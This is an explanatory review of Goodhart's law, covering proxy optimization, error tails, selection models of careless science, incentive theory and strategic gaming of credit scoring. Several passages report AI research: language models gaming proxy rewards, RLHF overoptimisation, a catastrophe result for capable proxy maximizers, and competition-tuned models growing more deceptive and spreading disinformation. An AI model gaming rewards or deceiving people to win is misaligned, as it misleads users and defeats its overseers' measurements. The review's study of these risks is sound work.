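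Neth objects that these methods require knowledge that people lack, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. To rank the sensitivities, a person must be able to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and holding an attribute constant is also hard without measuring it. This is a strong objection to the guarantee of reaching the best state, but a weaker one to modest improvement, because people can often tell that something is badly neglected without measuring it. For example, patients notice when doctors have stopped listening.

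Neth's own suggestion, which needs less knowledge, is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when life seems to be getting worse, and look for a better proxy. This approach may never reach the best state, or even improve on the starting point. It also fails when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes, since people may then stop too late or blame the wrong thing.

### Errors with thin and heavy tails

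The robot's proxy measures its attributes perfectly and is wrong only because it leaves others out. Real measures also contain errors, and the damage then depends on how large the rarest errors are. Suppose a committee ranks 10,000 applicants by their number of papers, and a database error has credited ten of them, at random, with 500 papers each that other people wrote. The top 1,000 applicants will mostly be productive scientists, but the top ten will be the people with faulty records, who are on average no better than a randomly chosen applicant.

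*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure *M* as the goal *G* plus an independent error ξ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the top fraction α of candidates by *M* and ask what happens as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. The outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of *G* and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. This happens much faster in a normal distribution than in a power law.

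| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, though the measure slowly becomes less informative among those selected |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of the unselected candidates |
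| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Measure and goal eventually become negatively correlated among those selected |

Even mild selection can do harm. For a bounded goal and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough lower limit on the fraction that can be selected safely, α = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population. If the correlation is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their examples where the goal also follows a power law, the harm starts only when the selector takes about one candidate in four million. The shape of the tails therefore affects how far drift goes as well as whether it happens, and few institutions have measured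 the tails of their errors.

If errors are independent of the goal, even the strong form of harm only removes the benefit of selection, and the committee ends up with average applicants. Outcomes can be worse than random choice only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

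Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined dependence more systematically. If goal and error are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the expected goal of candidates above a high threshold *m* is approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and no covariance, this is 0.8*m*. A covariance of −1 raises it to *m*, and a covariance of 1 lowers it to 0.71*m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure weakens.

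Their result depends on the assumption that the goal varies more than the error. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the same formula gives −0.25*m*, so stricter selection lowers the goal even though both tails are thin. Something like this could happen in science if carelessness added more papers than talent did, and the most careless laboratories gained the most.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to zero, its lowest possible value, so selection drives the goal towards zero. In this example, the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when the tail parameter is 3, and to an eighth when it is 4. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing which candidates tend to have large errors, as well as how thick the tail is.

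Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a measure that overstates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, the goal can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment in which a legal reasoning model was trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The training did not improve the model by the intended standard, but it did not make it noticeably worse either.

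These results suggest a kind of revision that takes little work. In the example above, a committee that checks the records of its ten highest-scoring applicants by hand would find the faulty ones without having to improve the measure for anyone else. This works as long as the checkers can recognise an error.

### Stopping before the optimum

Theorem 1 and the results on tails describe what happens when optimization goes to the limit. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked when to stop before that point. They studied reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. Their agents trained in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, on proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents optimized the proxy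 harder.

Their explanation is geometric. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in a space of possible behaviours, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. An agent can at first move straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to turn and follow the boundary, which may lower the true reward even while the proxy is still rising.

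If the trainer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the agent can safely continue while its path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, because every candidate for the true reward is then still rising. When θ is 30°, the rule is to stop once a step raises the proxy by less than half as much as an unobstructed step of the same length would. Karwowski and colleagues proved that this rule prevents the drop in true reward, and it did so in all their experiments. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the trainer has to guard against every reward within θ of the proxy. If the trainer underestimates θ, the rule may give no protection.

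One later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), limits the optimizer's capability instead of its training time. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capability is limited enough, maximizing a proxy with much less information can still improve on the present state of affairs. Finding suitable limits, or persuading competing developers to respect them, is harder than proving that they exist.

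The other approach is to stop, improve the proxy and start again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this on language models. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. After each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues collected new comparisons of the language model's latest answers and retrained the reward model. They used a much larger, fixed reward model in place of human judges.

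Overoptimisation generally shrank each round as the proxy came closer to the judge's preferences. The gains mostly tapered off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did far better than those trained on the latest round or on a sample. Restarting the language model from its original state in each round was also reliable. A model that had already overoptimised an earlier proxy often failed to recover when its training continued.

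In the experiment, better proxies reduced the problem, but habits learned under the old proxy could persist under the new one. Unlike a developer, who can go back to a saved copy of a language model, a university cannot go back to the staff it had before it started counting papers. Conditions in the experiment also favoured revision because the judge was consistent and the small language model could not influence how its proxy was revised.

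### The proxy treadmill

People respond when a proxy is revised, and the new proxy can be worse than the old one. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead, although a tail, unlike a corpse, did not prove that a rat had died. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, possibly because catchers had released them to breed, and some residents started rat farms. According to John and colleagues, the farm owners freed their now worthless rats when the programme ended, and the rat population surged.

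John and colleagues use the term "proxy treadmill" for an arms race in which agents find ways to produce a proxy with less effort and the regulator responds by changing its demands. They name three consequences: instability, because each revision opens new opportunities; escalation, in which the regulator demands more of the same proxy, as when universities ask for more papers; and elaboration, in which it modifies the proxy or adds others, as when universities add new citation metrics.

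The term comes from biology, where the process doesn't require conscious cheating. Mothers' bodies originally relied on a hormone early in pregnancy as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a mimic of it. Over several rounds of adaptation, mothers came to require much higher levels, and embryos began producing enormous quantities of a longer-lasting form.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's convergence result does not cover such cases because it assumes a fixed list of attributes and a robot that neither invents new ways to raise the proxy nor interferes with the person's revisions. Suppose there are 20 ways to raise a score without serving the goal. If each revision permanently closes one, the gaming stops after 20 revisions. If agents find a new way for each one the regulator closes, there are still 20 after any number of revisions. If each revision also reopens an old way,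 the regulator may end up repeating earlier revisions, as the platform's designers did when they alternated between two proxies. This is one reason to keep old checks when adding new ones. The advantage of training on all earlier comparisons in Wolf and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this.

Some proxies resist the cycle of gaming and revision. John and colleagues mention signals that are causally tied to the goal, which agents cannot inflate without achieving it, and costly signals, which can remain informative even as they inflate. For example, a lifeguard candidate can pass a supervised, timed 400-metre swim only by swimming well, whereas a candidate who is asked how many hours they have trained can game the test much more easily. Replacing an easily gamed proxy with one like the swimming test is progress, but for many goals, such as good government or scientific understanding,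 nobody has found a comparable test.

Pressure from a higher level can also limit gaming. If a sales department rewards its staff for the number of calls they make, they may keep the calls short and sell less. The company's revenue then falls, which gives its managers a reason to change the rule, and a company that never changes it may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade. It keeps departments in line with the company's profits, but does not help when profit itself is a poor proxy for what the public wants.

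A regulator that knows what is wrong with a proxy may still be unable to change it alone. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. Employers learned less from inflated grades than they would have from strict ones, but Princeton was competing for students with universities that still inflated grades.

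## Does drift need agents who calculate, or is selection enough?

Lenient grading can spread through universities because staff realize that strict grades would drive students away. It can also spread without this calculation if lenient departments attract more students, hire more staff and pass on their habits. Selection models leave out calculation, and their simulations show that inherited habits are enough to produce drift. Giving agents some choice can speed up or slow the drift, depending on whether they care about the goal.

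### Calculating agents and the case for weak incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who pays a worker for a job with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Some teachers went further, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

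In the model, the worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus rate α for each unit of measured performance. A teacher divides effort between tested and untested skills so as to maximize expected pay minus the personal cost of the effort, *C*. The employer anticipates this response when setting the bonus. If the teacher doesn't mind uncertain pay, the best rate is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ · (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on tested and untested skills, respectively, is worth to the employer. The subscripts on *C* denote second derivatives, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of untested effort the teacher withdraws for each extra unit of tested effort. The best bonus rate is the value of the extra test preparation minus the value of the teaching it displaces. Suppose both kinds of effort are worth 1 per hour. If an hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of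 other teaching, the best rate is 0.5, and if it displaces a full hour, the best rate is zero. If the teacher dislikes risk, noise in the test lowers any positive rate further.

The ratio can also be negative. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach the others, a bonus for test scores increases the teaching of both, and the employer should pay more than the tested skills alone are worth.

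Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. In their example, a builder renovates a house for an owner who can measure speed but not care, and the job is worthless without care. The builder likes working up to a point, say 40 hours a week, and on a fixed wage will divide those hours between speed and care as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes the builder put every hour into speed.

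This sudden switch depends on assuming that the builder finds an hour of either activity equally tiring. In the teaching example, where one kind of effort only partly displaces the other, a small bonus causes a small shift. The advice to weaken incentives when something important goes unmeasured still holds in that case, but the best bonus is usually above zero.

Some business practices fit the theory. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus. Franchisees lose money if they let the business run down, so strong short-term incentives are less dangerous for them than for salaried managers.

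In all these cases, somebody benefits from the goal and can change the incentives. Science as a whole has no such employer. Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that the market can eliminate a badly run firm, but nothing comparable eliminates a whole academic system or market economy that rewards the wrong things.

### Laboratories that never cheat

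In the simulation by Smaldino and McElreath, scientists never respond to incentives at all. Each of 100 laboratories has a fixed level of effort *e*, between 1 and 100, which represents the rigour of its methods. It also has a power *W*, the probability that it will detect a true hypothesis. In each time step a laboratory begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, so rigorous laboratories do fewer studies. Its false-positive rate, the probability that it will "confirm" a false hypothesis, is

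*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With power at its starting value of 0.8, these equations give the following results for a laboratory that does no replications:

| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | True findings published per step | False findings published per step | Share of papers that are false |
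|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting value) | 0.63 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 69% |
| 1 (minimum) | 1 | 67% | 0.08 | 0.60 | 88% |

A laboratory with minimal effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one with the starting level of effort. After each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most accumulated rewards, which come mainly from publications, founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, with a 1% chance of a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version 50 times, for a million steps each time. Effort declined and false discoveries increased, although no laboratory altered its methods to get ahead. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power evolve instead, the laboratories ended up confirming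 every hypothesis they tested, an outcome the two researchers call unrealistic.

The table also shows that the number of true findings rises as effort falls. The drift is harmful because readers cannot tell the 0.08 true findings from the 0.60 false ones. If they could do so easily, they might prefer the careless laboratories. The small gain in true findings depends on the assumption that carelessness never makes a laboratory miss a real effect.

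*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kohrt rewrote the program from its published description and got final values within 1% of the originals for the basic results. Kohrt also found a coding error in the part of the program that lets laboratories repeat earlier studies, but correcting it did not change the conclusion. Such a rewrite can show that a program matches its description, but not that the description is accurate about science. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* tests one assumption by weakening selection so that any laboratory can found another, with a probability proportional to its publications. The results were only slightly less dramatic.

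Smaldino and McElreath did not carry out a full sensitivity analysis, but they expected their interpretation to hold as long as negative results are harder to publish or lower effort increases output. Both conditions hold in Stewart and Plotkin's *The natural selection of good science* (2020), yet careful science can survive in that model. Its laboratories can use effort to choose better hypotheses as well as to test them. The share of their hypotheses that are true rises from 1% at minimal effort towards 25% at very high effort. A careful laboratory that slightly reduces its effort therefore tests more false hypotheses, rejects most of them and publishes less. In the simulations, effort rose and the false-positive rate stayed close to 4%, the lowest that the available methods allowed. When every laboratory received equally good hypotheses regardless of effort, effort collapsed, as it had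 in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

Careless science remained a second stable state in this model. A laboratory that makes minimal effort confirms every hypothesis it tests, while a careful one can confirm little more than a quarter. Careful laboratories survive because inherited habits change in small steps, and a small reduction in effort means they publish fewer papers. A laboratory that jumped straight to minimal effort would publish more than any careful one. Careful science was also stable only if the best methods could keep false positives to about 8% or less.

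The historical evidence doesn't settle which model is closer to the truth. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure showed no trend over time. Poor methods persisted despite repeated warnings, but the data don't show them getting steadily worse. Braganza argues that the data fit a system in which drift has stopped partway.

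### Combining choice and inheritance

Braganza's model represents an agent's work as an arrow whose length is the agent's effort, *e*. One axis points towards the proxy and another towards the goal. The goal angle γ between the axes describes how good the proxy is. The practice angle θ, between the arrow and the proxy axis, describes what the agent's methods are good for. The agent's two results are

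proxy = *e* cos θ

goal = *e* cos(γ − θ)

Suppose the goal angle is 45°. A wholly proxy-oriented agent (θ = 0°) produces 1 unit of the proxy and 0.71 units of the goal per unit of effort, while a wholly goal-oriented agent (θ = 45°) produces 0.71 units of the proxy and 1 unit of the goal. To match the proxy-oriented agent's proxy score, the goal-oriented agent must make 1.41 times the effort. The cost of effort in the model rises with the square of effort, so it doubles.

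If the goal angle is 120°, a wholly proxy-oriented agent produces −0.5 units of the goal per unit of effort, so working harder does more damage. A wholly goal-oriented agent lowers its own score with every unit of effort and cannot compete. At 45°, the same shift towards the proxy reduces the amount of the goal produced per unit of effort by at most 29%, and competition might draw out enough extra effort to make up for the loss. Braganza argues that complex institutions offer more opportunities for gaming and so often have goal angles closer to 90° than to 0°, but does not measure the angle for any real institution.

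In each time step the agents look at one another's proxy scores and adjust their effort. A survival threshold separates winners from losers, and the level of competition, *c*, is the fraction who lose. When *c* is 0.9, only the top tenth are above the threshold. Each agent tries to maximize

*U* = *g* · goal + prospect − *e*²/*t*

The constant *g* is the strength of an intrinsic motive, such as a scientist's wish to find out the truth, and *t* is talent, which averages 10. The prospect term is the value of being above the threshold or the pain of being below it. It follows prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more than gains, so a score 1 unit above the threshold is worth 1, while a score 1 unit below it is worth −2.25. Agents consider eleven changes in effort, from −10 to +10, and pick the best.

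Selection then acts on their methods. In the base runs, each loser has a 10% chance of leaving the profession, and its replacement inherits the practice angle of a randomly chosen winner, plus a random change with a standard deviation of 2°. Talent is not inherited. An agent can decide how hard to work but cannot change the methods it inherited.

Braganza simulated 100 agents with a goal angle of 45° and starting practice angles spread evenly between the two axes, for an average of 22.5°. When agents had no intrinsic motive, their average angle fell towards the proxy over 100 steps, and it fell faster under stronger competition. But output of the goal was highest when competition, *c*, was about 0.6, because agents made less effort when competition was weaker, and many fell so far below the threshold when it was stronger that they gave up. Agents with goal-oriented methods were especially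 likely to give up, even when they were talented. Some losers also contributed more to the goal than many winners.

Braganza then ran the model for 10,000 steps with *g* set to 1. The average practice angle fell but levelled off well above zero. The intensity of competition affected how quickly it reached that level, but had little effect on the level itself. The best level of competition was now about 0.2, down from 0.6 in the short runs. Part of this drop may be due to the intrinsic motive, which the short runs did not include.

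Braganza calls the result lock-in. The agents know how little they contribute to the goal, but an agent who switched to more goal-oriented methods would have to work harder for the same score.

### Why an intrinsic motive stops the drift

Agents whose methods contribute almost nothing to the goal get little satisfaction from their work, so they put in less effort. Eventually this costs them more in the competition than they gain from their efficient methods. A simplified calculation shows where the balance lies. Replace the prospect term with a constant value *k* for each unit of proxy. An agent with practice angle θ then chooses the effort

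*e* = (*t*/2) · [*g* cos(γ − θ) + *k* cos θ]

Selection favours the practice angle that produces the highest score, *e* cos θ. Setting the derivative of this score to zero gives

tan 2θ = *g* sin γ / (*k* + *g* cos γ)

Now suppose that agents can choose their methods as well as their effort. They pick the angle with the highest utility, which satisfies

tan θ = *g* sin γ / (*k* + *g* cos γ)

The right-hand sides are identical, so agents who choose their methods end up at exactly twice the angle that selection produces. For a goal angle of 45° and equal values of *g* and *k*, the angles are 22.5° with choice and 11.25° with selection. In Braganza's full simulation, letting agents adjust their practice angle also roughly doubled its equilibrium value. A larger angle means less drift. The table shows the effect on the goal in the simplified version, again with *g* equal to *k*.

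| Goal angle | Goal per unit of effort, no intrinsic motive | With the motive and inherited methods | With the motive and chosen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under selection, even an extremely strong intrinsic motive can bring methods no more than halfway to the goal axis, because the motive helps an agent survive only if it raises the agent's proxy score. Agents who choose their methods face no such limit, but without an intrinsic motive they choose full proxy orientation and reach it much faster than they would under selection.

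To test these results, Braganza varied one parameter at a time in more than 100 additional runs. The goal angle and the strength of the motive largely determined where practices settled, while competition and the rate of selection mainly determined the speed. Drift also stopped short of full proxy orientation when winning and losing had fixed values of 1 and −1, and when agents reproduced in proportion to their scores. An earlier version of the model, in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018), used a different utility curve and produced similar main results.

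The finding that moderate competition is best was less robust. It disappeared when Braganza combined proportional reproduction with a linear prospect term, because agents far below the threshold no longer had a reason to give up. It also depends on the quality of the proxy. With a goal angle of 90°, the proxy score still peaked at a competition level of about 0.6, but goal performance peaked at a much lower level. Someone who saw only the proxy scores would therefore make the system too competitive. They could also misjudge the intrinsic motive, which can raise goal performance while lowering the proxy score when the goal angle is above 90°.

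Braganza's lock-in should reverse if the proxy improves or the motive grows stronger, because the end state depends on the goal angle and the motive but not on the starting point. Even when every agent began wholly goal-oriented, practices drifted to the same equilibrium, as long as new agents' methods varied a little from those they inherited. But in Stewart and Plotkin's model the starting point matters, so a field that has fallen into careless habits may stay careless while an otherwise identical field with a better history remains careful.

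### Which claims hold across the models?

| | Holmstrom and Milgrom | Smaldino and McElreath | Braganza |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents decide | How much effort each task gets | Nothing | How hard to work and, in some runs, which methods to use |
| How methods spread | They don't | New laboratories inherit them | New agents inherit them |
| Concern for the goal | Workers do some good work without a bonus | Scientists are honest, but this has no effect on selection | An intrinsic motive of adjustable strength |
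| What can limit the drift | The employer weakens the bonus | Effort reaches its minimum | Agents who contribute little lose the will to compete |

All three models support the claim that drift can happen without fraud or malice, and Smaldino and McElreath's shows that it doesn't require calculation either. Ethics training would therefore be a weak remedy where everyone is already honest, unless it also changed which methods spread.

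The models agree on the direction of drift only when serving the goal lowers an agent's proxy score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers have limited time, Smaldino and McElreath's rigorous laboratories publish less, and Braganza's goal-oriented agents score lower for the same effort. When good work also improves the score by enough, as in Stewart and Plotkin's model or when a teacher's tasks support each other, the pressure can favor the goal instead. It is therefore important to know whether people in a real institution who do the job properly score lower on the measure.

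The three models differ in how far drift goes. It can continue until effort reaches its minimum, stop partway, or stay small because an employer keeps the bonus low. All three keep the measure itself fixed, although Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories replicate one another's work, which slowed the decline but did not stop it.

### Do AI agents have an intrinsic motive?

If firms replace employees with AI systems, drift may not stop partway unless those systems have something that works like Braganza's intrinsic motive. Braganza warns that such systems may lack the moral constraints or the intuitive understanding of the goal that the model assumes.

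El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested language models in simulated competitions for customers, voters and social media users. Optimizing the models for success raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception increased even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so we can't tell from them how common deception was at the start, and the audiences were simulated. The experiment is still fairly good evidence that an instruction to be honest is a poor substitute for a motive to be honest that persists under competition.

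Braganza's motive also has a fixed strength that selection cannot change, whereas training an AI system on a proxy can change its dispositions as well as its methods. In the simplified calculation, a stronger motive raises an agent's score when the goal angle is 45°, so a developer who kept the highest-scoring systems would keep the motive too. The motive lowers the score when the goal angle is 120° and practices are within 30° of the proxy axis, which is where the proxy does the most harm, so the same developer would discard the systems that had it.

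AI systems may also differ from people in how their effort varies. Drift stops in Braganza's model because people put in less effort when their work seems pointless. If an AI system works equally hard at everything, its score is highest at a practice angle of zero, however much it values the goal. Valuing the goal could then make a difference only if the system can choose its methods, for example by refusing to write a misleading advertisement, and its owner keeps using it afterwards. In El and Zou's sales simulation, an owner who kept the less deceptive model would have given up a 6.3% increase in sales.

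## What changes when agents respond imperfectly, look ahead or coordinate?

Most people who face a metric have a rough idea of the rule, try something, and sometimes share what they learn with others. They fall between the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, who calculate perfectly, and the laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's, which do not calculate at all. Models that assume perfect calculation tend to overstate how precisely people game a rule, and models that assume agents act independently can badly understate how often many of them fail together.

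### Loan applicants who know the rule

Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for cases in which software sorts people into classes, such as good and bad borrowers, and people alter what the software sees. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose credit score reaches a cutoff θ. In the standard model, each applicant knows the cutoff and changes a score of *x* to whatever score *x′* maximizes

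γ · *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is 1 if the bank approves a score of *x′* and 0 otherwise, γ is the value of approval to the applicant, and *c* is again the cost of the change. The change raises the score, which is the bank's proxy, but does not make the applicant more likely to repay.

Suppose the cutoff is 620, approval is worth $100 and each extra point costs $2. An applicant who starts at 590 pays $60 to reach 620 and gains $40 overall. One who starts at 560 would have to pay $120, so they stay at 560. Everyone who starts between 570 and 620 therefore ends up at exactly 620, because a higher score would bring no further benefit.

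Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly rational agents who face a yes-or-no rule either do not respond at all or produce a jump in the distribution of scores, with an empty stretch below the cutoff and a spike at it. Real data often show no such jump. Lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, but the scores in a 2003 dataset run smoothly through 620. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives a restaurant just below a rounding threshold a reason to post fake reviews, but researchers found no significant jump at those thresholds either.

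This does not rule out gaming of credit scores or reviews. Lenders also look at other information, and a restaurant cannot control what its real customers write. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps, because teachers who marked the papers nudged students over the pass mark. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012 removed most of that opportunity. The standard model seems to fit people who, like these teachers but unlike their students, can both see the target and hit it exactly.

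Small changes to the model don't remove the problem. If moving is harder for some applicants than for others, that changes who moves but not where they stop. Applicants who only roughly maximize their payoff may overshoot the cutoff, but they never stop short of it, so the gap below it remains.

### A few honest applicants can remove the equilibrium

A rule is stable if the bank would choose it again after seeing the data it produced. Suppose applicants with an original score of 600 have a 50% chance of repaying, the chance rises steadily with the score, and the bank wants to approve anyone more likely than not to repay. If scores are evenly spread and everyone games the rule, a cutoff of 630 is stable. Applicants who started between 580 and 630 all end up at 630, and slightly more than half of them will repay, so the bank has no reason to turn the group away.

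If the model also includes a few applicants who never alter their scores, the bank rejects those at 610 or 620 even though they will probably repay. No gamers remain in that range, so the bank can gain accuracy by lowering the cutoff to 600. Gamers who started between 550 and 600 then get in, and most of them will not repay, so the bank starts raising the cutoff again.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable cutoff exists if any fraction of applicants, however small, never responds while the rest respond perfectly. In their simulation, the cutoff swung widely even when only about 1% of agents did not respond. An equilibrium that disappears when so few agents fail to respond is a poor basis for predicting where an institution will end up.

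The assumption of perfect gaming can also lead the bank to harm creditworthy applicants. If it expects every applicant to gain up to 50 points to get approved, its best cutoff is 650, which admits exactly those who started at 600 or above. But a creditworthy applicant who starts at 610 must then spend $80 raising their score to get a loan worth $100. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure this harm by the social burden, the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to get approval. They compare the standard model with a broad class of alternatives in which agents never spend more than approval is worth and never lose approval when the cutoff falls. Under mild conditions, the best cutoff in the standard model imposes a burden at least as high as the best cutoff in any alternative. If many real applicants do nothing to raise their scores, the 650 cutoff also shuts out good borrowers who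 stayed at 610.

### People who misjudge the cutoff

Noisy response, the alternative proposed by Jagadeesan and colleagues, assumes that people respond optimally to a slightly mistaken idea of the rule. Each applicant perceives the cutoff θ as θ + ξ, where the error ξ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the true cutoff is 620, an applicant who believes it is 610 may stop at 610 and get no loan, while another who believes it is 635 may raise their score 15 points more than necessary. As a result, the spike in scores at 620 spreads out and the gap below it fills in.

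When behaviour is smoother, stable rules exist again, even if some applicants never respond. Moving the cutoff by *d* points can change the share of applicants in any range of scores by at most *d*/(2σ). If σ is 20, raising the cutoff by 4 points changes that share by at most 10 percentage points. In the standard model, even the slightest rise moves everyone at the cutoff. In simulations, the best cutoff and the social burden both fell as σ grew, and the standard model's results returned as σ approached zero.

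Imperfect responses make gaming more gradual and less precise, so predictions of sudden jumps become less reliable. But they may not give the bank a better proxy. When everyone games perfectly, a cutoff of 650 still separates applicants who started above 600 from those who started below. When people misjudge the rule by different amounts, some good applicants stop short of the cutoff and some bad ones get through, and no cutoff can fully separate the two groups.

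Noisy response also assumes that the errors are centred on the truth, which would be false if a popular website gave everyone the same wrong cutoff. It keeps σ fixed too, so it leaves out any gradual improvement in what applicants know. If AI assistants told applicants exactly which score to aim for, σ would shrink and the jumps could appear after all.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders use phone-use records to decide who gets a small loan. By one 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such loans. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how people game such systems. They gave 1,557 people an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid cash instead.

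In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. In others, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example with 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent after 6 p.m. Comparing the two showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and simple averages were easier than complicated statistics such as the variability of call lengths. In the study's 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues put the cost coefficient for outgoing calls at about 14 times that for outgoing texts, so in their model the same payment per action would produce about 14 times as many extra texts as extra calls. Hypothetical survey questions were a poor guide to what people actually did, giving much closer estimates for the two, at 5.4 and 3.8.

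The final weeks resembled a real lending decision. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income or high intelligence. It used one of two kinds of formula, assigned at random. The standard kind predicted such traits from ordinary phone use, with no allowance for gaming. The robust kind used the weights that would predict best if everyone shifted each behaviour by β/*c*, where β is the behaviour's weight and *c* its manipulation cost. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts.

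Revealing the formula reduced the standard formula's performance by 23% and the robust formula's by 9.3%. Anticipating manipulation thus reduced the loss from transparency by 59%, although this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 22% to 96%). An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported a loss of about 8% for the robust formula.

Participants did not behave like the applicants in the standard model. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that people who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see it often moved in the wrong direction. People who described themselves as tech-savvy found manipulation easier. Such differences cause much of the harm from gaming, because a formula can subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. Occasionally the differences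 help, because gaming is a useful signal if the people who find it easiest are also the ones the lender wants.

The experiment suggests that gaming does moderate harm. It caused real losses, but a decision-maker who had measured it could prevent more than half of them. However, the stakes were only a few dollars a week, and participants had little time to learn. Average behaviour in an experiment is also a poor guide to what the most determined person will do. Björkegren and colleagues cite a fraudster who spent several months studying one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards and then took $30,000 in a single day.

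### The slower side leads

Agents can reasonably respond only to the current cutoff if the bank revises its rule once a year, but many online platforms revise theirs within hours. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that how fast each side adapts relative to the other determines whose choices shape the outcome.

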